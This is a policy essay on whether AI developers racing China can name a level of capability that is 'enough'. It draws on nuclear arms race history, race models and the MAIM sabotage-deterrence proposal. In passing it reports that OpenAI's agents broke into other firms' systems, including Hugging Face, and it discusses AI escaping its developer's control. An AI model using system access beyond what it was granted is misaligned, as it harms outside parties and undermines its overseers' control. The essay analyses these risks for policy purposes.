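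The percentages in these models come from invented inputs, so they can show what makes a race more dangerous but not how dangerous the present one is. The results also depend much on the assumption that all safety work slows a company down. In practice some safety work saves time, since a company whose agents break into other firms' systems loses weeks dealing with the consequences, as OpenAI did. The first two models also count only the harm from the winner's carelessness. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's system cause harm too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side's caution then protects everyone but slows only that side. AI resembles this version more closely, as several companies already run systems that could get out of control.

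Both models also assume that a team cannot stop or choose how capable to become. This matters even more for the argument about thresholds, because it means neither model can show that building more is better than stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The result depends on how much the winner gains and how likely it is to lose control of what it has built.

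### Seeing a rival stop

Fudenberg and Koh's model also lets firms stop scaling, and they ask when two competitors would do so. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. For example, a firm would keep scaling if another month would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster. Later, when another month would raise profits by 1% and carry a 2% risk, the firm would prefer to stop, but only if its rival also stopped, because stopping alone would reduce its profits without removing the risk.

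If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the monthly risk exceeds the monthly gain. A firm can safely stop first because it knows its rival will see this and follow. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms could either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to go first.

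Knowing how capable a rival is can make a close race more reckless, but knowing promptly that a rival has stopped makes stopping possible. Embedded evaluators could report whether a company has halted a training run without revealing how good its model is. Jervis also suggests dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking much. For instance, two countries could agree to slow down for a month at a time.

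The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own profits. A company that weighed its losses this way would ignore the lives of people outside it, and could stop scaling much later than the public would want, even if monitoring were perfect.

### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb programme began with a clear lead threshold, which was to get the bomb before Germany did. The essay *always the target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, describes this as the overriding reason refugee scientists from Europe joined. The physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that they could deter Hitler from using one.

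Fear of a German bomb, the original reason for the programme, lost force long before the work ended. British scientists learned as early as summer 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they did not persuade their American colleagues, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying he stayed on because he could not rule out a German shortcut. He resigned late that year, once he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the full story of his departure is more complicated.

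The harm condition held, because a German bomb was a specific and terrible danger. Because so little was known about German progress, the need condition seemed to hold at first, but it later failed. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would not succeed.

The programme did better on one part of the risk condition than AI developers have so far. Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, although some kept worrying until the first test. Their answer to the risk of an arms race was weaker. The Nuclear Museum recounts that Niels Bohr had discussed that risk with Rotblat at Los Alamos.

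The conduct condition failed because the programme continued after its original reason lapsed, even though Rotblat changed his own behaviour. Its defenders can say that the United States was still at war with Japan and had never promised to stop if Germany did. That is true, and it shows how easily a project started for one purpose can be continued for another when nobody has written down when it should end.

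### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the alarm mainly to the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights that began in 1957, but accepts that American intelligence estimates contributed.

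| Source and date | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| National estimate, August 1958 | Perhaps 500 missiles in 1961, or at the latest in 1962 |
| National estimate, 1959 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 |
| US Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that the first successful CORONA spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, and that a mission in late 1961 proved the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of hidden missiles. The September 1961 estimate, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, had already announced a "sharp downward revision". The 1959 projection was 35 to 50 times too high. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles,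 so the gap was ten to one in America's favour.

The Air Force's dissent in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* gave the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as one reason to believe it had many missiles. Qian finds the same kind of inference in American views of Chinese AI.

The harm condition held, since a Soviet force of hundreds of missiles could have threatened the United States. But the United States did not need to catch up. The conduct condition failed again, because the build-up continued after the correction. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. American leaders had other reasons to want missiles, but the gap was the reason they had given publicly. On the risk condition, the later Soviet response is at least consistent with a security dilemma. A 1963 estimate published by the US State Department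 put the number of working Soviet launchers at 105 to 120, so the threat that Americans had imagined in 1959 was becoming real.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman nevertheless approved work on it in January 1950.

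Jervis uses this dispute to illustrate how bad it would be to come second, a question that applies to any race. Opponents of the crash programme thought America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A country can wait to see what its rival does if it can safely be second for a while, but it will build at the first sign of danger if it believes it can't.

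Supporters of the hydrogen bomb named a harm, but they had to explain why America's atomic bombs would not deter a Soviet Union with hydrogen bombs. The harm and need conditions were therefore in dispute when Truman decided, and later events have not settled them. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. This suggests that the Soviet Union would probably have built one anyway, as supporters claimed, but nobody can know what it would have done if the United States had held back.

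The risk was that both countries would end up with much more destructive weapons, and they did. In its decision, the United States set no level or lead at which it would stop, so reaching the goal first could not trigger any restraint.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These cases are a reason not to accept a stated gap without proof, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect whether to continue scaling.

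A developer may lose control of its own AI, whereas a missile does not launch itself. This risk weakens the case for racing, because the winner could suffer the harm it was trying to prevent. The same risk also gives a state a reason to care who builds the system, since a careless rival's accident could harm everyone. Which effect is stronger depends on how much safer the leader's system would be. Teller's colleagues could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable way to show that a much more capable model will stay under control.

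Followers also copy leaders more easily in AI than in the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union relied on spies for help in building its first atomic bomb, while an AI developer can learn from a rival's model by asking it questions. This copying weakens the case for scaling to keep a lead, but the race models leave it out because they fix each side's capability separately. The leader's knowledge can also be useful in bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

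Private companies build AI for profit, which on balance makes restraint harder. A government that stops buying missiles saves money, but a company that stops scaling may lose customers and disappoint its shareholders. Jervis expects cooperation to be harder when powerful domestic interests want the arms for their own sake. On the other hand, American AI companies are subject to one government, which could slow them all at once, while no authority could do the same to the United States and the Soviet Union.

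AI capability is much harder to count than missiles, because satellite photographs can show launchers but not what the models in a data centre can do. Even with missiles, analysts had to decide what to count, and American estimates didn't give the number of launchers priority over the number of missiles until late 1959, according to a CIA (1975) history. The difficulty of measuring AI capability makes agreements about capability levels harder to verify, which strengthens the case for continued scaling. It also weakens that case, because a claim to be falling behind is just as hard to verify. Chips and power supplies are easier to see, so they are AI's closest equivalent to launchers.

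Finally, America's atomic monopoly lasted four years, and neither side's later lead in nuclear weapons was permanent. If AI leads are also temporary, a country that falls a few months behind can catch up, and the case for taking large risks to avoid that is weak. The case for racing is much stronger if AI can improve itself fast enough to make a lead permanent, but the rival would then have the same reason to race. Bauschard relays a warning from a 2025 FP Analytics report that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

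## Does deterrence supply a level that is enough?

A country that wants a lead over its rival can never be sure it has built enough. Nuclear strategists found a goal that seemed to avoid this problem, and that both rivals could reach at the same time. The goal was deterrence by retaliation, which means discouraging an attack by being able to do terrible damage to the attacker afterwards. It takes a force that can survive a surprise attack, reach its targets and destroy more than the attacker is willing to lose. A country with such a force has enough even if its rival has ten times as many weapons, because the extra weapons don't reduce the damage the rival would suffer in return.

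The level still depends on how well the rival can destroy the force on the ground or shoot it down in flight. If the rival gets better at either, the country needs more weapons or better protection.

### McNamara's criterion

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, put numbers on this idea. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in his Systems Analysis Office, later explained them in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the US State Department's *102. Editorial Note*, which summarises the book, officials decided that American forces were sufficient if they could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The policy became known as assured destruction.

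Enthoven's office worked out how much damage a given number of warheads would do, counting only those that reached their targets:

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% |
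| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

Two hundred warheads meet both parts of the criterion. Beyond 400, extra warheads destroy almost no additional industry, because the large industrial centres are already gone. The death toll keeps rising, but more slowly. Between 100 and 200 warheads, each extra one kills about 150,000 people, while between 1,200 and 1,600, each extra one kills fewer than 20,000.

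The calculations were rough. *The Effects of Nuclear War* warns that estimates for thousands of explosions, extrapolated from single ones, are suspect, and that nobody can say how survivors would cope. The criterion was a political judgement, which the president and Congress accepted. McNamara also stated it in other ways. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, quotes one version that called for destroying 30% of the population and a 1964 version that called for destroying 25% of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. According to the table, destroying 30% of the population takes 400 warheads, so a modest change in the criterion doubles the force required.

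In a text published by Brookings (2012), the strategist Keith Payne objects that such formulas define how much is enough with only "apparent mathematical precision". The table gives the damage from 200 warheads, but it can't show whether fear of that damage would stop a particular Soviet leader in a crisis.

### A ceiling or an excuse?

McNamara wanted the criterion to limit the arsenal. The armed services kept asking for more weapons. According to *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, his adviser William Kaufmann recalled McNamara repeatedly asking "What's the ceiling on this thing?", and McNamara's staff then made "some arbitrary assumptions" to arrive at a ceiling.

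The United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967, more than 150 times the 200 that would meet the criterion. Many were short-range weapons that could not have reached Soviet cities, but the long-range force was also much bigger than 200.

Part of the difference comes from the weapons a country expects to lose. The number it needs before an attack is:

weapons needed = weapons to deliver / (share that survive × share that reach their targets)

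If half the weapons survive and 80% of those get through, delivering 200 takes 200 / (0.5 × 0.8), or 500. If planners assume that only a quarter survive, they need 1,000. If they also want bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to do the job alone, they need 3,000. Each assumption is a defensible precaution, but together they multiply the requirement by 15, from 200 to 3,000, even though the damage that counts as enough stays the same.

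A country also wants weapons for purposes other than retaliation, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as limiting damage to one's own side, fighting on the battlefield and gaining political prestige. Limiting damage means destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, which the Federation considers "essentially hopeless" against thousands of them. But a country that tries will want more weapons whenever its enemy builds more, so no fixed number is enough for that purpose.

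The criterion did some good as a cap. It gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests, and the number of American intercontinental missiles stopped growing at just over 1,000 in 1967. But from 1970 the Air Force fitted more than half of them with three warheads each, so their destructive force kept growing. The criterion could not restrain people who wanted weapons for other reasons, or who could increase something it did not count. An AI developer that promises to stop at a given amount of training compute could similarly keep improving its methods.

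### What would survive in an AI contest?

Applying this idea to AI requires identifying an equivalent of the surviving force. The most obvious candidates are the nuclear forces that the United States and China already have. A country that is behind in AI can still destroy its rival's cities. That is enough to deter the rival as long as the rival can't use AI to disarm it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives reasons to think that even superintelligence would struggle to prevent nuclear retaliation. A country can physically disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones might block some missile launchers, but they would probably miss others, leaving dozens of warheads available. That many would not meet McNamara's criterion, but few governments would knowingly accept the loss of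 dozens of cities.

A country's own AI is a less reliable deterrent. The country could threaten to answer an attack with AI-driven cyberattacks, but these stop working if the other side fixes the flaws they exploit. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND warned a Senate committee of a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim completely unable to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. If the AI depends on a few large data centres, those are also easier to find than a submarine.

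Even AI that isn't the best in the world can help deterrence by protecting the forces that would retaliate. It is capable enough for this purpose if defenders can keep nuclear command, communications and essential infrastructure working under attack. Some of this protection doesn't need AI, which weakens the need condition for scaling. But when defenders need AI to find flaws before the attacker's AI does, the level they need rises as the attacker's AI improves.

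### When a lead threatens the other side's deterrent

The argument fails if one country's lead becomes large enough to make the other's nuclear weapons useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 400 warheads and expects half to survive a first strike. It can retaliate with 200. If its rival uses AI to locate and disable all but 10% of them, it can retaliate with only 40. To retaliate with 200 again, it would need 2,000 warheads. The arsenal needed to threaten the same damage would therefore grow with the rival's lead.

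A country that expected a rival's AI to make its nuclear forces vulnerable could build more weapons, hide them better or attack the AI project before it was finished. This is a serious problem for people who want a lead for safety. Aschenbrenner presents the power to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces as an advantage of a long lead, but the opponent would have the strongest reason to attack just before the leader acquired that power.

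Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that such a moment will come. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to advance through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single breakthrough would give one country complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and spread out and protect their data centres. He compares this to the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, based on making the AI sector resilient and countering new AI-enabled weapons. They state that it is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

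These proposals come closest to an AI version of "enough", because a country can protect itself without overtaking anyone. But Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall "decisively behind", and he gives no number for that. Parity is a more modest goal than a lead, and both countries can have it at once, but each still has to keep building while the other does.

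### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was the executive whose advertisement had told Trump that America must win the AI war. They argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because a rival that controlled the system could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Since each state knows this, they argue, none would dare to race for sole control. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

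The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down. It would start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. In the worst case, states could attack targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM works in the opposite way to mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, so each country needs a minimum level of force. MAIM threatens an attack before a rival's project succeeds, which sets a maximum level of AI capability that neither country may pass alone. Mazarr thinks this reverses what kept the peace in the Cold War, when both sides were safer because neither could gain by striking first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept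 that the structure is different. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say that it only has to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

The maximum is a capability threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, which is full recursive self-improvement. The red line is therefore a stopping threshold that a foreign rival enforces. It has a clear advantage over the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks because the developer can't quietly rewrite it. MAIM also removes much of the reason to race, because a state that got ahead would become the target. But it doesn't require a developer to stop scaling before the red line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends staying competitive in AI.

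### Can a rival see the red line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line. The deterred state must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The other four conditions are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that its threat outweighs what the deterred state could gain, and that the deterred state weighs losses against gains.

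MIRI thinks the plan fails mainly because there is no obvious red line at which an attack becomes justified. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually. A model built for ordinary programming may turn out to be able to do AI research too, and people can make it more capable after training. Once a rival sees thousands of AI systems doing research by themselves, it may have little time to act.

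Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency might steal more candid documents than a company would hand over, but it would have to interpret them without being able to ask anyone what they meant.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to notice. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a company can automate its research without outsiders seeing any effect.

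AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that observers can go wrong in two ways. They can miss a real advance, or they can mistake normal work for a threat and attack for no reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has crossed the line. The country's spies detect 80% of real crossings, but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years in which there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is:

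(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = about 30%

If the country attacked after every alarm, about seven attacks in ten would hit a project that had not crossed the line. It could wait for better evidence, but would then miss more real crossings.

MIRI would move the red line earlier, to things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This line would be better for enforcement, and it fits the compute limits that other MIRI researchers have proposed. But it would mean giving up some benefits of AI, and nobody could use it to justify scaling up to the point just before AI research is fully automated.

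### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is an easy target because it relies on enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, companies with weak security, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A state could protect all this, but only with money and time that it would otherwise put into research.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. A company can restart a corrupted training run from a version saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the critique's author had not seen sabotage halt development in any game.

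The historical evidence is mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the cyberattacks on Iran, the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea as precedents. Sabotage helped delay the Iranian and German programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, halting at 0 and having its project ruined by sabotage at -5. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5/105, or about 5%, so sabotage would have to stop the project at least 95% of the time to deter it. If the saboteur also threatened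 wider attacks that would lower the value of failure by another 100, it would need to stop the project only about half the time, but that threat is much closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It makes the project slower and more expensive, encourages the state to choose less dangerous methods, and shows other governments how far it is prepared to go. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way of gaining time, but a weaker one of the claim that no state will try.

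Better security creates another problem for MAIM. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and others want companies to protect their models from theft, but many of the same measures would also protect them from sabotage and foreign observation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became hard to sabotage secretly, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attacks. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM would have a reason to oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. A company that stopped short of that level would leave its models easier for criminals and foreign governments to steal.

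### Would escalation stop?

The RAND critics fear that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and feel pressure to strike on unclear evidence. They also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, the lower steps of the ladder do too little damage and the higher ones risk a nuclear war.

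Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. States would be tempted to attack a threatening project even if no one had named this strategy. In their view, agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would make those attacks less likely to start a war. This reply works if the two governments agree on such measures. If they only adopt the threats, they could be worse off, since a published policy of sabotage gives each side another reason to suspect the other of preparing an attack.

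RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the simplest version of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeated dealings could change that result.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the whole sequence, taking the United States as the leader. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would take action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

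0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = about 25%

The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Not all of those cases would end in a major war, since a cyberattack can disrupt a training run without killing anyone. But a developer that justifies scaling on national security grounds should count this risk against scaling.

As of late 2026, neither the United States nor China seems to have adopted the policy. In 2025, MIRI asked why, if the logic was so compelling, states were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects. Mazarr answers that American officials believe they can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a long competition and do not see a decisive defeat approaching.

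### What each side could verify

A level that counts as enough can restrain two rivals only if each can check what it needs to know about the other. Some of those facts are much easier to check than others:

| What a country wants to know | How it could find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its own nuclear forces would survive an attack | Exercises and attacks by its own testers | It can't test against AI it hasn't seen |
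| How many AI chips its rival has, and where | Satellites, supply records, inspections | Smuggled or scattered chips |
| What its rival uses them for | Devices that confirm where chips are, inspections of data centres | The rival has to let inspectors in and may fear for its secrets |
| Whether AI is doing research without people | Access to staff, records and unreleased models | The rival would have to grant METR-like access to a foreign power |
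| Whether a dangerous accident has happened | A communication channel | The rival has to notice and report it |

A second analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that it is a mistake to apply arms control methods, which count and cap weapons, to a general-purpose technology, and that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. The objection to arms control methods applies less to chips than to capabilities.

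In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an item in the last row of the table. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the same arrangement, though the Chinese statement uses the term AI. At the summit, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

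VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government explained what counts as an incident under the agreement, how the channel would work or which agency would run it. Trump said he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and that the United States would not share its advances because it was so far ahead. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still under development.

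VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes experts' suggestions about what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

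The channel is useful for preventing a mistake, but it can't verify that either country has stayed below a capability threshold. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might take it for the first step of a sabotage campaign. A prompt and credible explanation could keep China from responding in kind. But China would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had carried out real sabotage would also have good reason to call it an accident.

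EconoTimes also reports that the governments plan to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models. They could use those talks to agree on what "automated AI research" means and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. Each government would still have to decide how much access to its laboratories to give the other.
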